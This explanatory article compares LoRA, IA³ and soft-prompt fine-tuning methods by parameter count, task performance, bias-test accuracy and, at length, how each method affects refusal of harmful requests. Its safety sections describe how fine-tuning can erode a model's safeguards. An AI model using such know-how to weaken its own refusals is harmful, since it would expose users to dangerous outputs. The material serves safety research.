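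Hu and colleagues also measured how much LoRA at rank 4 had changed one of GPT-3's query matrices. The original matrix had a size of 61.95 (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and the change had a size of 6.91, about a ninth as much. Along the directions that the change used, the original matrix had a size of only 0.32. This was more than the 0.02 along random directions, so the matrix already responded slightly to the features that LoRA amplified. LoRA added a response more than 20 times as strong. A change that is small relative to the whole matrix can therefore be very large for a few features, and nothing in the method prevents those features from also affecting refusals.

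### Merging LoRA into the weights

$BA$ has the same shape as $W_0$, so a developer can add the two once and store the result:

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

The merged model has the same structure and speed as the original. Hu and colleagues wanted this because adapters in the original sense, small extra layers, slow a model down. Two such designs made GPT-2 Medium 21% and 30% slower when processing one short input at a time.

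A developer who keeps $A$ and $B$ can undo the merge by subtracting their product, which recovers $W_0$. But a merged matrix applies the same change to every input, so a company that serves many customers from one model can't easily process requests for different customers in one batch. It can keep the corrections separate instead, which requires some extra computation. Hu and colleagues estimated that 100 versions of GPT-3 adapted with rank-4 LoRA need about 354 gigabytes in total, rather than 35 terabytes as full copies.

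A soft prompt can't be merged into the model's weights, because it consists of extra vectors that the model attends to and isn't equivalent to a change in a weight matrix. It takes up input positions while it is attached, but twenty virtual tokens use only about 0.24% of an 8,192-token input, so the lost space rarely matters at that length.

### IA³'s rescaling of activations

*Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (Liu, Tam and colleagues, 2022) introduced IA³, which stands for "Infused Adapter by Inhibiting and Amplifying Inner Activations". The team, a different group from the developers of P-tuning, wanted a method that could learn from a few dozen examples, train very few parameters and mix inputs for different tasks in a single batch. Prompt tuning allows mixed batches, but they could not get reasonable accuracy from it.

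In each layer, IA³ trains one vector for the keys, one for the values and one for the activations inside the feed-forward network. The model multiplies each activation by the matching entry of the trained vector, an operation written $\odot$. For example, $(2,\,0.5,\,0)\odot(3,\,4,\,5)=(6,\,2,\,0)$, which doubles the first activation, halves the second and switches off the third. With the vectors in place, attention becomes

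$$\alpha_{ij}=\mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i\cdot(l_k\odot k_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right),\qquad \mathrm{output}_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,(l_v\odot v_j)$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is an attention weight, unrelated to LoRA's $\alpha$. The feed-forward network becomes

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=W_2\big(l_{\text{ff}}\odot\gamma(W_1x)\big)$$

where $\gamma$ is the network's usual non-linear function. The vector $l_k$ changes which positions attend to which, $l_v$ changes the information that passes between them, and $l_{\text{ff}}$ changes the processing at each position.

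All three vectors start with every entry equal to one. Since $1\odot k_j=k_j$, and likewise for the values and the feed-forward activations, both formulas initially reduce to the originals. IA³, like LoRA, therefore leaves the model's behaviour unchanged at the start of training.

IA³ can also be merged, because $l\odot(Wx)=(l\odot W)x$, where $l\odot W$ multiplies each row of $W$ by the matching entry of $l$. LoRA can add only a few new combinations of features, whereas IA³ can change every row of a matrix at once, but only by scaling it or flipping its sign. IA³ also has no counterpart to the input $(2,2)$ in the LoRA example. If training sets an entry of $l$ to zero, the matching activation is zero for every request.

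Studies do not always apply IA³ to the same activations. Taraghi and colleagues rescaled queries instead of keys in their main experiments. This makes little difference in the basic attention formula, because $(l\odot q)\cdot k=q\cdot(l\odot k)$. *PEFT-Bench* (Belanec, Pecher and colleagues, 2025), which compares seven methods on Llama 3 8B Instruct, reports 196,608 trained parameters for IA³. That number is consistent with rescaling the 4,096 outputs of the feed-forward network rather than the 14,336 activations inside it.

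### Counting the trained parameters

According to Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, a width of 4,096, and feed-forward networks with an inner width of 14,336. It has 32 query heads but only 8 key and 8 value heads, so its keys and values are 1,024 numbers wide.

For LoRA at rank 4 on the query and value matrices, each matrix needs 4 × (inputs + outputs) parameters:

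$$32\times\big[\,4\,(4096+4096)+4\,(4096+1024)\,\big]=1{,}703{,}936$$

IA³ on the keys, values and inner feed-forward activations needs

$$32\times(1024+1024+14336)=524{,}288$$

A soft prompt of 20 virtual tokens at this width has 81,920 parameters, so LoRA trains about 21 times as many and IA³ about 6 times as many. Applying LoRA to more matrices widens the gap. Each Llama 3 layer has four attention matrices and three feed-forward matrices (listed as gate, up and down in *Mini-Sequence Transformer*, 2024). Applying LoRA at rank 4 to all seven in every layer trains 10,485,760 parameters, 128 times as many as the soft prompt.

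| | Prompt tuning | P-tuning | Prefix-tuning | LoRA | IA³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What training changes** | 20 virtual tokens | An auxiliary network that produces 20 virtual tokens | 20 keys and 20 values per layer | $A$ and $B$, at rank 4 | Three vectors per layer |
| **Where it acts** | Input | Input | Attention in every layer | Query and value matrices | Keys, values, feed-forward activations |
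| **Trained parameters, Llama 3 8B** | 81,920 | 81,920 kept; more during training | 1,310,720 | 1,703,936 | 524,288 |
| **Uses context length** | 20 positions | 20 positions | 20 positions | None | None |
| **Can be merged** | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| **No-change start** | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Prompt tuning trains the fewest parameters of these methods, so if soft prompts do more damage to a model's behaviour, the cause must be something other than parameter count. Possible causes include where the vectors act, how training changes them, and the fact that adding them changes the model's output even before training. The low count doesn't show that soft prompts are safe, either, because even one virtual token can draw a large share of the attention in every layer.

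Published parameter counts for P-tuning can be much higher than the size of the finished soft prompt because they include the auxiliary network. Belanec and colleagues list 53,130,752 parameters for P-tuning, more than three times the 14,680,064 for LoRA at rank 16, although their finished soft prompt has only 409,600.

### Which methods people use

LoRA accounted for 96% of the public configurations that Taraghi and colleagues examined. The most common LoRA ranks were 4, 8 and 16, and P-tuning users most often chose 20, 50 or 100 virtual tokens. These counts exclude models that companies keep private.

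Hugging Face's *Parameter efficient fine-tuning methods* advises developers to try a written prompt first, move to a soft prompt if the written one works, and use adapters if neither is enough. It describes adapters as generally more expressive. It also advises developers to measure how much existing knowledge the model retains, because any fine-tuning step may erase some of it.

### How well the methods learn new tasks

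Most direct comparisons favour adapters. In Hu and colleagues' GPT-3 experiments, full fine-tuning scored 73.8% on WikiSQL, and LoRA scored 73.4% with 4.7 million trained parameters. Trained vectors scored 70.1% when placed in every layer and 63.1% when placed only at the input. The differences were much smaller on MultiNLI, where the model only has to label how two sentences relate. Input vectors scored 88.6%, full fine-tuning 89.5% and LoRA 91.7%.

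These results complicate the finding by Lester and colleagues that prompt tuning catches up with full fine-tuning as models grow. GPT-3 is about 16 times the size of their largest model, yet soft prompts at the input still fell more than ten points short on WikiSQL. Like Li and Liang's results on restaurant descriptions, this suggests that soft prompts have more trouble when the model must write structured text than when it must choose a label. Performance also dropped significantly when soft prompts exceeded 256 virtual tokens at the input, or 32 when the vectors went into every layer. Hu and colleagues suspected that extra virtual tokens push the input further from what the model saw in pretraining, but they did not test this.

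Prompt tuning also performed poorly in the IA³ experiments. Liu and colleagues used T0-3B, a relative of T5 already trained to follow written task instructions, and gave it between 20 and 70 examples of each new task. IA³ was the only parameter-efficient method to beat full fine-tuning. Accuracy with prompt tuning swung widely during training, which the researchers thought might point to an optimisation problem. They normally trained for 1,000 steps, while Lester and colleagues had used 30,000, so prompt tuning may have needed more training.

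PEFT-Bench is a more recent and much broader comparison. Belanec and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct separately on 27 datasets covering language understanding, mathematics and programming. They used 100 virtual tokens for prompt tuning and P-tuning, 32 for prefix-tuning, and rank 16 for LoRA. The table gives their overall averages and three individual results. In QQP the model judges whether two questions mean the same thing, in CoLA it judges whether a sentence is grammatical, and in GSM8K it solves school mathematics word problems.

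| Method | Average, 27 datasets | QQP | CoLA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | not given | 0.5 | 78.3 | 79.2 |
| LoRA | 80.1 | 88.2 | 89.7 | 69.1 |
| IA³ | 74.7 | 86.3 | 88.9 | 68.3 |
| P-tuning | 51.7 | 78.2 | 85.8 | 49.2 |
| Prompt tuning | 50.0 | 0.7 | 76.8 | 73.6 |
| Prefix-tuning | 45.9 | 12.7 | 45.5 | 37.8 |

Some of the published averages don't quite match the individual scores, which average 77.9 for LoRA and 54.7 for P-tuning, but the order of the methods stays the same. By the same calculation, the model averages 56.6 with no further training, so all three kinds of soft prompt made it worse on average at the tasks they were meant to teach. In several cases the score fell to zero, which Belanec and colleagues attribute mostly to the model giving the same label every time.

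The three soft-prompt methods seem to have failed for different reasons. With prompt tuning, scores on many datasets barely moved from those of the original model, which suggests that the soft prompt had learned very little. Prefix-tuning and P-tuning changed the model a great deal, sometimes for the worse. On GSM8K, even the adapters lowered the score by about ten points, although the model had trained on problems of that kind. Prompt tuning lowered it least, but it may have disturbed the model so little because it had hardly learned its task. A fair test of disturbance therefore has to check how well each method learned.

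Belanec and colleagues used one learning rate, 0.00005, for all the methods and did little tuning of other settings. They say soft prompts would probably need separate tuning for each dataset to do better. Their companion paper, *PEFT-Factory* (2025), supports this. In it, prefix-tuning scored 88.8 on CoLA with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, nearly twice its score with the 8-billion-parameter model in PEFT-Bench. PEFT-Bench is therefore good evidence that soft prompts are harder to use without careful tuning, but weaker evidence about the best they can do.

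## The case that soft prompts disturb a model more than adapters do

PEFT-Bench mainly measures how well each method teaches a new task, so its scores can't show which kind of method disturbs a model more. Taraghi and colleagues tested this directly by training soft prompts and adapters on the same models with the same harmless data, then giving the tuned models harmful requests and questions about social groups. On average, models with adapters stayed about as safe as before or became slightly safer. Models with soft prompts more often became less safe, and they also made more mistakes on the questions about social groups.

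### How the comparison worked

The researchers started from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, and tuned each one with LoRA, IA³, prompt tuning and P-tuning. They left out prefix-tuning, so the only soft prompts their results cover are those at the input.

They wanted training data that would not teach the models to be less safe, so they chose two popular datasets that other researchers had already cleaned. UltraChat contains multi-turn conversations generated by ChatGPT. In UltraFeedback, each request comes with four responses, which GPT-4 scored for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. The highest-scoring response serves as the good example, and a random one of the other three as the worse example. The team drew about 20,800 training examples from each dataset.

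The researchers used two training objectives. One was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the next-token training used in instruction tuning, and the other was DPO, which needs the pairs of responses that only UltraFeedback provides. They also varied the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, and the number of epochs, or passes through the data. They tested six settings.

| Objective | Data | Learning rate | Epochs |
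|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | UltraFeedback | 0.00002 | 1 |
| SFT | UltraChat | 0.00002 | 1 |
| SFT | UltraFeedback | 0.00002 | 5 |
| SFT | UltraFeedback | 0.001 | 5 |
| DPO | UltraFeedback | 0.00002 | 5 |
| DPO | UltraFeedback | 0.001 | 5 |

DPO would not run on Gemma for technical reasons, which left 22 combinations of model and setting. Training each combination three times with each of four methods made 264 tuned models. The analysis covers 235 of them, because the researchers excluded failed runs and models that could no longer hold a coherent conversation.

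Each tuned model then answered the 330 HEx-PHI requests in its own chat template, and Llama Guard 2 judged the responses. With 30 requests in each of the 11 categories, one response changes a category's score by 3.3 points and the total by 0.3.

This tests the choice of method better than comparing models from a public repository, where developers would have used different data and settings. When LoRA and P-tuning give different safety scores on Mistral, the original model, data, objective, learning rate and number of epochs are the same. However, identical settings may not suit every method equally well. Belanec and colleagues, who also used one learning rate throughout, thought soft prompts probably needed separate tuning.

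### Changes in safety

Over all 235 models, the safety score fell by an average of 2.58 points, which was not statistically significant. Some scores rose and others fell, partly cancelling out in the average. The table gives the change for each method after five epochs of SFT on UltraFeedback, averaged over the four models.

| Method | Change in safety score, in points | Unsafe responses per 330 requests, compared with before |
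|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 4 | +4.9 | About 16 fewer |
| IA³ | +1.0 | About 3 fewer |
| Prompt tuning, 20 virtual tokens | −6.3 | About 21 more |
| P-tuning, 20 virtual tokens | −15.3 | About 50 more |

LoRA raised the score at both ranks, by 6.1 points at rank 8 and 7.1 at rank 16. Whether P-tuning lowered the score depended on the prompt's length, and the score rose slightly with 50 or 100 virtual tokens.

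#### Statistical significance

Taraghi and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test on results from all the settings to find out which differences between methods could be due to chance. The test compares two methods by taking the difference in each matched pair of results, ranking the differences by size, and checking whether the positive and negative ones roughly balance. It gives a p-value, the probability of an imbalance at least this large if the two methods had the same effect. They called a result significant when p was below 0.05, and applied a stricter standard when comparing all the methods with one another, because running many tests makes a false positive more likely.

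Compared with the original models, safety fell significantly with both prompt tuning and P-tuning and rose significantly with IA³. It also rose with LoRA. The researchers describe that rise as significant too, but its p-value of 0.0587 is just above their own threshold.

In the direct comparisons, IA³ was significantly safer than both soft-prompt methods, by margins that the researchers class as large. LoRA was significantly safer than P-tuning but not significantly safer than prompt tuning, which matters in practice because LoRA is the usual alternative to a soft prompt. This doesn't show that LoRA and prompt tuning are equally safe. They were about 11 points apart in the table above, and a test with at most 22 matched pairs can easily miss a real difference. The pairs also came from only four models, so they provide less evidence than 22 independent pairs would.

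The changes also varied more with some methods than with others. Their standard deviation was 3.1 points for IA³, 4.8 for prompt tuning, 6.6 for LoRA and 10.9 for P-tuning. A developer who uses P-tuning can therefore expect a lower safety score and be less certain of the result.

#### Differences between the four models

Mistral's safety changed the most. Adapters made it much safer, while P-tuning lowered its median score by up to 20 points. Llama's safety hardly changed with any method. Qwen and Gemma stayed stable with adapters and became less safe with P-tuning. Prompt tuning had almost no effect on Qwen and lowered Gemma's score slightly.

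Much of LoRA's average gain probably comes from Mistral. The average rise of 4.9 points over four models amounts to about 20 points in total. Llama and Gemma started at 94 and 92, so they could have gained at most 14 points between them, while Mistral started at 55 and had far more room to improve. Training on UltraFeedback's highest-rated responses may have made Mistral answer harmful requests more carefully, although the researchers did not test this. For a model that already refuses most harmful requests, adapters seem to preserve safety rather than improve it.

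Mistral can't account for the whole P-tuning result. The average fall of 15.3 points over four models adds up to 61, which is more than Mistral's starting score, so at least one model that had been much better at refusing harmful requests must also have become less safe.

Gemma was the only model whose safety fell significantly when the researchers combined all the methods. But all of its results come from SFT, because DPO would not run on it. SFT gave more variable safety scores than DPO (a standard deviation of 9.9 points against 3.5), and only SFT produced a significant fall from the starting level. Some of Gemma's apparent fragility may therefore come from SFT.

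#### Differences between kinds of harm

P-tuning significantly lowered safety in all 11 categories, and prompt tuning did so in seven. Adapters raised safety in some categories, including malware and physical harm. For hate and violence, economic harm, and tailored financial advice, both kinds of soft prompt lowered safety while at least one adapter raised it. IA³ was safer than P-tuning in eight categories, and LoRA was safer than P-tuning in nine. This consistency makes it unlikely that a few unusual requests caused the overall result.

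But safety on requests for child-abuse content fell significantly with all four methods, including the adapters. The average fall was 4.9 points from a starting level of 98, or about one and a half more unsafe responses out of 30. Averaged over all methods, the largest falls were 7.4 points for fraud and deception and 6.2 for adult content. A developer who looked only at LoRA's total score would miss a drop in a single category.

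#### Differences between training settings

The two datasets, two learning rates, two objectives and two training lengths produced no significant differences in overall safety. The learning rates differed by a factor of 50, which partly answers the worry that the researchers chose a bad one for soft prompts. But the test combined all four methods, so it could have hidden an effect specific to one of them. Among the settings tested, the choice of method affected safety more than the choice of settings. The datasets covered a narrow range, however, since both contain general-purpose conversations.

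### A second judge

These safety scores depend on Llama Guard 2, an automated judge that can make mistakes. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found that a later version, Llama Guard 3, marked many incoherent answers from a LoRA-tuned model as unsafe. If soft prompts made models less coherent, similar errors could make the prompts look more dangerous than they are.

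Taraghi and colleagues checked their results by having GPT-4.1 label 19,800 of the same responses, which came from models trained with SFT on UltraFeedback using all four methods and a second version of LoRA at rank 8. They instructed GPT-4.1 to label a response unsafe if it gave real help with something harmful and safe otherwise, including when it refused, so meaningless text should count as safe.

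| Method | Unsafe according to Llama Guard 2 | Unsafe according to GPT-4.1 | Responses on which they agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 4 | 13.8% | 15.8% | 91.8% |
| IA³ | 17.8% | 21.1% | 90.0% |
| Prompt tuning | 28.8% | 28.5% | 86.0% |
| P-tuning | 34.1% | 32.5% | 88.6% |

The two judges, Llama Guard 2 and GPT-4.1, ranked the methods in the same order, and their unsafe rates had a correlation of 0.95 across the 60 combinations of method, model and repeat. GPT-4.1 marked slightly more adapter responses and slightly fewer P-tuning responses as unsafe, which reduced the gap between LoRA and P-tuning from about 20 points to 17. An error specific to Llama Guard 2 could therefore explain only a small part of the gap.

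All 19,800 responses came from tuned models, so the check supports the ranking of the methods but can't confirm that adapters made models safer than they were originally. This matters most for IA³, because its gain of 1.0 point is smaller than the 3.3 points by which the judges disagreed about it.

The figures for prompt tuning are also not fully consistent. The four original models gave unsafe responses to an average of 18.7% of requests, so a rate of 28.8% would mean a fall in safety of about 10 points, rather than the 6.3 reported for five epochs. The two figures may come from slightly different sets of runs. By either figure, prompt tuning reduced safety much more than both adapters did.

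### Losses on the bias test

The second half of the evidence comes from BBQ-Lite, the multiple-choice test that includes the question about a boy and a girl after a mathematics lesson. Each question appears in two opposite forms, such as who is bad at mathematics and who is good at it, so a model that always answers "the girl" fits the stereotype once and contradicts it once. The researchers corrected 32 faulty questions and removed 200 others, leaving 15,876 in nine areas such as age, religion and nationality.

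The test measures accuracy and bias separately, and the two can move in unexpected ways. Suppose a model answers 100 questions that lack the deciding information. It correctly says "unknown" 60 times, gives 25 answers that fit a stereotype and gives 15 that go against one. Its bias score is

$$(1-0.60)\times\left(2\times\frac{25}{40}-1\right)=0.40\times0.25=0.10$$

After further training, suppose it says "unknown" only 40 times, with 33 answers that fit a stereotype and 27 that go against one:

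$$(1-0.40)\times\left(2\times\frac{33}{60}-1\right)=0.60\times0.10=0.06$$

The bias score has improved even though the model now makes 20 more unjustified guesses about people and gives eight more answers that fit a stereotype.

Something similar happened with prompt tuning. The next table covers the same five-epoch UltraFeedback training as the safety table. Accuracy is in percentage points, and bias scores are on their own scale, where a negative change means less bias.

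| Method | Accuracy, deciding information missing | Accuracy, deciding information given | Bias score, information missing | Bias score, information given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 4 | −5.9 | +0.2 | +0.007 | 0.000 |
| IA³ | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Prompt tuning, 20 virtual tokens | −9.4 | −12.5 | −0.040 | −0.001 |
| P-tuning, 20 virtual tokens | −21.6 | −9.6 | −0.002 | +0.021 |

Over all the settings, both soft-prompt methods significantly lowered accuracy on both kinds of question. LoRA lowered it only when the deciding information was missing, and IA³ caused no significant change. None of the four methods changed the bias scores significantly. The abstract of the first version, from November 2025, reported that soft prompts increased bias, but the revised version reports only worse accuracy.

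The direct comparisons give LoRA less support here than on safety. In the next table, a method's name means that it did significantly better.

| Comparison | Safety | Accuracy, information missing | Accuracy, information given |
|---|---|---|---|
| IA³ and prompt tuning | IA³ | IA³ | IA³ |
| IA³ and P-tuning | IA³ | IA³ | Not significant |
| LoRA and prompt tuning | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
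| LoRA and P-tuning | LoRA | Not significant | Not significant |
| LoRA and IA³ | Not significant | IA³ | Not significant |
| Prompt tuning and P-tuning | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |

IA³ did better than soft prompts in five of six comparisons, while LoRA did better in only one of six. So the claim that adapters as a group disturb a model less depends heavily on IA³, which few developers use.

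IA³ may also preserve behaviour less well than these results suggest. The changes rounded to zero on every measure, over nearly 16,000 questions, most likely because training at these settings hardly altered the model. When the researchers rescaled keys instead of queries, accuracy on questions with missing information fell by 8.5 points, although the difference between the two versions was not significant.

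The accuracy scores are also hard to interpret because the models had to reply with only the option they chose. If a reply included other text, the researchers used pattern matching to extract the answer. A tuned model that had become worse at following this instruction could lose accuracy without treating social groups any differently. The fall in accuracy when the deciding information was given may also be partly unrelated to bias, since those questions test reading comprehension as much as fairness.

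The choice of original model mattered at least as much here as it did for safety, but the models ranked differently. Llama, the most stable model on safety, was among the worst here. In a quarter of its runs, accuracy on questions with missing information fell by 30 points or more. Qwen started with 95% of these questions right and showed no significant loss. It did well even with prompt tuning, which gave poor results on every measure when used on Llama. Training settings also had more effect than they did on safety. DPO preserved accuracy better than SFT, and the lower learning rate preserved it better than the higher one when the deciding information was missing.

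### Training on code

Tuning on conversations might disturb a model's refusals more than tuning on other data would, because conversations train it directly on how to respond to people. Taraghi and colleagues therefore tuned another 96 models on CodeAlpaca, a set of programming tasks with solutions. The tuned models' safety differed significantly from that of the original models, both overall and in nine of the 11 categories. Their accuracy on the bias questions with missing information also changed significantly.

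The researchers then compared these models with matching ones trained on UltraFeedback and found no significant difference in safety. The models trained on code did somewhat better on bias questions that included the information needed to answer them. This disturbance is therefore not limited to chat data. Because these tests combine the four methods, they are evidence about the effect of the task, not about whether adapters are safer than soft prompts for programming.

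### The lack of a replication

As of December 2026, no other team appears to have published a replication of the safety comparison. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) got the opposite result in the closest earlier work, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, where prefix-tuning did less damage than LoRA when they deliberately trained Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples. Training a model to be harmful is a different test from training it on ordinary conversations, so both results can be right.

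The evidence so far comes from one team and four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Larger models may react differently. The team's three repeats of each run guard against accidents of a single training run, but they can't reveal a problem in the software or settings that all the runs share. A replication with different software, newer models and separately tuned learning rates would be much more informative than further repeats.

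### Why soft prompts might do more damage

Taraghi and colleagues think the difference probably comes from where each method acts. They say an adapter adds a small set of trained weights and leaves the model's safeguards largely untouched. Soft prompts, they suggest, "rewrite the input representation and the activation path", which could let a harmful request bypass those safeguards. They recommend adapters as the default where safety is critical, and extra filtering or a separate guard model for anyone who uses soft prompts.

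Soft prompts could plausibly disturb a model more than adapters do. A model learns to refuse by training on requests written in ordinary tokens. The vectors of a soft prompt need not match any token, so they may put the model in a state that its safety training never covered.

However, the researchers propose this explanation without testing it. They measured the models' responses, not the internal activity that leads to a refusal. To test the idea, someone would have to identify that activity in the original model and check whether a soft prompt suppresses it more than an adapter does when both have learned the task equally well.

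The explanation also fits some of the results poorly. LoRA changes calculations throughout the network, so it is not obvious that an adapter leaves the safeguards more intact. Prompt tuning and P-tuning put the same kind of vectors in the same place, yet at 20 virtual tokens P-tuning lowered safety by more than twice as much as prompt tuning did. If altering the input were enough to bypass safeguards, prompt tuning should have made Qwen less safe, but it barely reduced Qwen's safety.

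For Gemma, the researchers suggest a more specific explanation, citing work by Chen and colleagues on which neurons are most involved in safe behaviour. In Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, these neurons were mainly in the deeper layers, while in Gemma 7B they were concentrated in the first and last layers. A soft prompt changes what the first layer receives, so Gemma's safeguards might be more exposed. But Mistral lost more safety with P-tuning than Gemma did, even though its safety neurons are mostly in deeper layers.

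The cause may be the vectors each soft prompt started from, rather than the place where it acts. The team started every soft prompt from random vectors and names the choice of starting vectors as a question for further research.

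## The case that soft prompts disturb a model less

Training a soft prompt changes only a few vectors at the model's input and leaves the network that processes them unchanged. Some researchers see this as an advantage, but Taraghi and colleagues suspect that soft prompts do more damage because they change the input.

Lester and colleagues argued in 2021 that an adapter changes the function a network computes, because it can rewrite activations at any layer. They meant the original adapters, but LoRA and IA³ change the function too. Prompt tuning leaves the function fixed and adds to its input, so training can't alter the model's "general understanding of language". Lester and colleagues also thought that so few parameters would have little room to memorise accidental patterns in the training data. Later researchers have put more weight on the fact that removing the soft prompt restores the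 original model exactly, so a company can add a new task with no risk to the old ones.

Removing a soft prompt always restores the original model, but the points about fixed weights and small size are predictions about how the model behaves with the prompt attached, and experiments can test them.

### Using a new skill on unfamiliar text

Lester and colleagues tested their prediction on T5. They trained it to answer questions about Wikipedia passages from SQuAD, then gave it six other sets of questions without further training, keeping the soft prompt attached. The scores are F1, which measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

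| Question set | Source of the text | Full fine-tuning | Prompt tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (used in training) | Wikipedia | 94.9 | 94.8 |
| TextbookQA | Textbooks | 54.3 | 66.8 |
| BioASQ | Biomedical text | 77.9 | 79.1 |
| RACE | Exams | 59.8 | 60.7 |
| RE | Wikipedia | 88.4 | 88.8 |
| DuoRC | Films | 68.9 | 67.7 |
| DROP | Wikipedia | 68.9 | 67.1 |

Prompt tuning did better on four of the six new datasets, including TextbookQA, where it led by 12.5 points. The researchers observed that it tended to help most when the new text differed most from the training text. But the average gain of 2.0 points across the six datasets depends on TextbookQA, as the other five show an average loss of 0.1 points.

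A second test gave a similar result. After training to recognise duplicate questions on Quora, the prompt-tuned model correctly classified 76.3% of sentence pairs from news articles, compared with 73.1% for the fully fine-tuned one. When the models were trained on the news pairs and tested on the Quora questions, the two methods scored almost the same.

These results show that a model with a soft prompt can apply a new skill to unfamiliar text at least as well as a fully fine-tuned model. They don't show whether the model kept its older behaviour, and they don't cover LoRA, which appeared later the same year.

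### Forgetting other languages

Vu, Barua and colleagues (2022), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Generation*, measured the loss of an existing ability. They trained mT5, a version of T5 pretrained in many languages, to summarise how-to articles using only English examples, then gave it articles in other languages. The correct output for a Thai article was a Thai summary, but a model just trained on English for 100,000 steps may write in English instead.

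The table gives results for the largest model, with 13 billion parameters. The summary quality scores use a version of ROUGE that also works for languages written without spaces between words. ROUGE measures how much a summary overlaps with a reference text.

| Measure | Full fine-tuning | Prompt tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Summary quality, Thai | 30.1 | 37.4 |
| Summary quality, Vietnamese | 34.0 | 38.0 |
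| Summary quality, Hindi | 23.1 | 17.9 |
| Output in Russian for Russian articles | 57.5% | 84.4% |

Prompt tuning usually preserved the other languages better than full fine-tuning did, although it learned the English task less well. The exception was Hindi, where prompt-tuned scores varied a lot between runs and the worst runs produced many summaries entirely in English. Fully fine-tuned models tended to mix English words into Hindi or Vietnamese sentences, while prompt-tuned models mostly kept to one language, though occasionally the wrong one.

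Freezing the weights did not prevent forgetting, however. The longer Vu and colleagues trained a soft prompt on English, the more unwanted English the model produced. Longer prompts had a similar effect. Going from 1 virtual token to 10 improved the Thai summaries by 4.8 points but cut the share of output in Thai by 8 points, and going from 10 to 100 made both worse. Full fine-tuning caused forgetting much faster. By the first saved checkpoint, after 5,000 steps, more than 60% of the characters in the fine-tuned model's Russian and Thai output were from the basic set used for English.

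The published scores probably understate the forgetting, because the researchers reported the checkpoint for each language that did best on 250 validation examples in that language. A developer with no Thai examples, for example, would not know when to stop training.

This is good evidence that small size helps, because shorter prompts and shorter training runs both preserved more of the model's ability in other languages. But LoRA trains few parameters too. Vu and colleagues compared prompt tuning only with full fine-tuning, and they expected many of the benefits of training fewer parameters to carry over to other methods. Their experiment therefore supports parameter-efficient methods in general more than it supports soft prompts over adapters. They also found that replacing 1% of the training data with unlabelled multilingual text made both methods more likely to answer in the right language.

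### A soft prompt that absorbs the task's format

A soft prompt can also protect a model whose weights do change. *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (2022) attributes much of the loss of general ability during fine-tuning to "format specialization". For instance, a model fine-tuned to answer only "true" or "false" may keep giving those answers when asked for a translation. The researchers found that format specialization tends to happen at the beginning of fine-tuning.

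The ProMoT method first trains a soft prompt, which learns the format of the task, and then fine-tunes the model with that prompt attached. Since the prompt already produces the right format, fine-tuning is less likely to build it into the weights, and the developer can remove the prompt when the model has to do something else. Models trained this way generalised better to tasks very different from the one they were trained on.

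The order of the stages was essential. Training the prompt and the weights together did not help, and neither did fine-tuning with a fixed random soft prompt. Replacing the learned prompt with a written one worked far less well. The researchers could not theoretically guarantee how much of the format the soft prompt would absorb.

ProMoT is evidence that a soft prompt can hold a change that would otherwise go into the weights. But the benefit to other tasks comes when the prompt is absent. With the prompt attached, the model is likely to keep using the format the prompt was trained to produce.

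### Matching LoRA with one to three virtual tokens

The most direct recent support for soft prompts over LoRA comes from *Your Model Already Knows: Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Apple. They taught Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes images and text, to find objects in 20 specialised image collections, including aerial photographs, industrial parts and medical scans. Each collection supplied only ten labelled training examples. The score, mean average precision (mAP), runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how many of the objects the model finds and how accurately it labels and locates them.

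The soft prompts had one, two or three virtual tokens, depending on the collection. The researchers placed them between the image and the text of the request and initialized them with the embedding of a space character. For LoRA, they adapted all seven weight matrices in each layer and tried six ranks.

| Method | Trained parameters | Detection, mAP |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 10.8 |
| Soft prompt | 7,168 on average | 14.2 |
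| LoRA, rank 4 | 10.9 million | 12.1 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 43.6 million | 12.8 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 174.6 million | 14.2 |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 349.2 million | 13.6 |

The soft prompt matched the best LoRA with about 24,000 times fewer parameters. The team then used a test called NaturalBench to check how well the model still answered ordinary questions about pictures. The original model scored 37.1, and the researchers reported exactly zero loss with the soft prompt. The rank-64 LoRA cut the score by 35%, to about 24, and the rank-128 LoRA cut it by 56%, to about 16.

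#### How firm the tie is

The equal detection scores come from single training runs, and the soft prompts' results varied widely with the random seed. The researchers retrained both methods with three seeds on nine of the collections, one of which neither method could learn. LoRA had the higher average on five of the other eight. The mean of those eight averages was 12.3 for LoRA and 11.3 for the soft prompt. LoRA's results were also usually much steadier across seeds. A developer who trains one soft prompt may therefore get a noticeably worse result than the reported score.

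The position of the soft prompts also affected the scores on the nine collections. Soft prompts between the image and the text averaged 12.4, while those at the front of the input, the usual place in language models, averaged only 9.6, not much above the untrained model's 8.9. The method that tied with LoRA is thus quite different from putting 20 virtual tokens in front of a text conversation, as Taraghi and colleagues did.

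### Why the loss is exactly zero

The soft prompt caused no loss on NaturalBench because the researchers left it out of that test. They explain that the weights are frozen and the prompt is omitted on other tasks, so the model is identical to the original. They kept the LoRA adapter in place, however, when they tested it.

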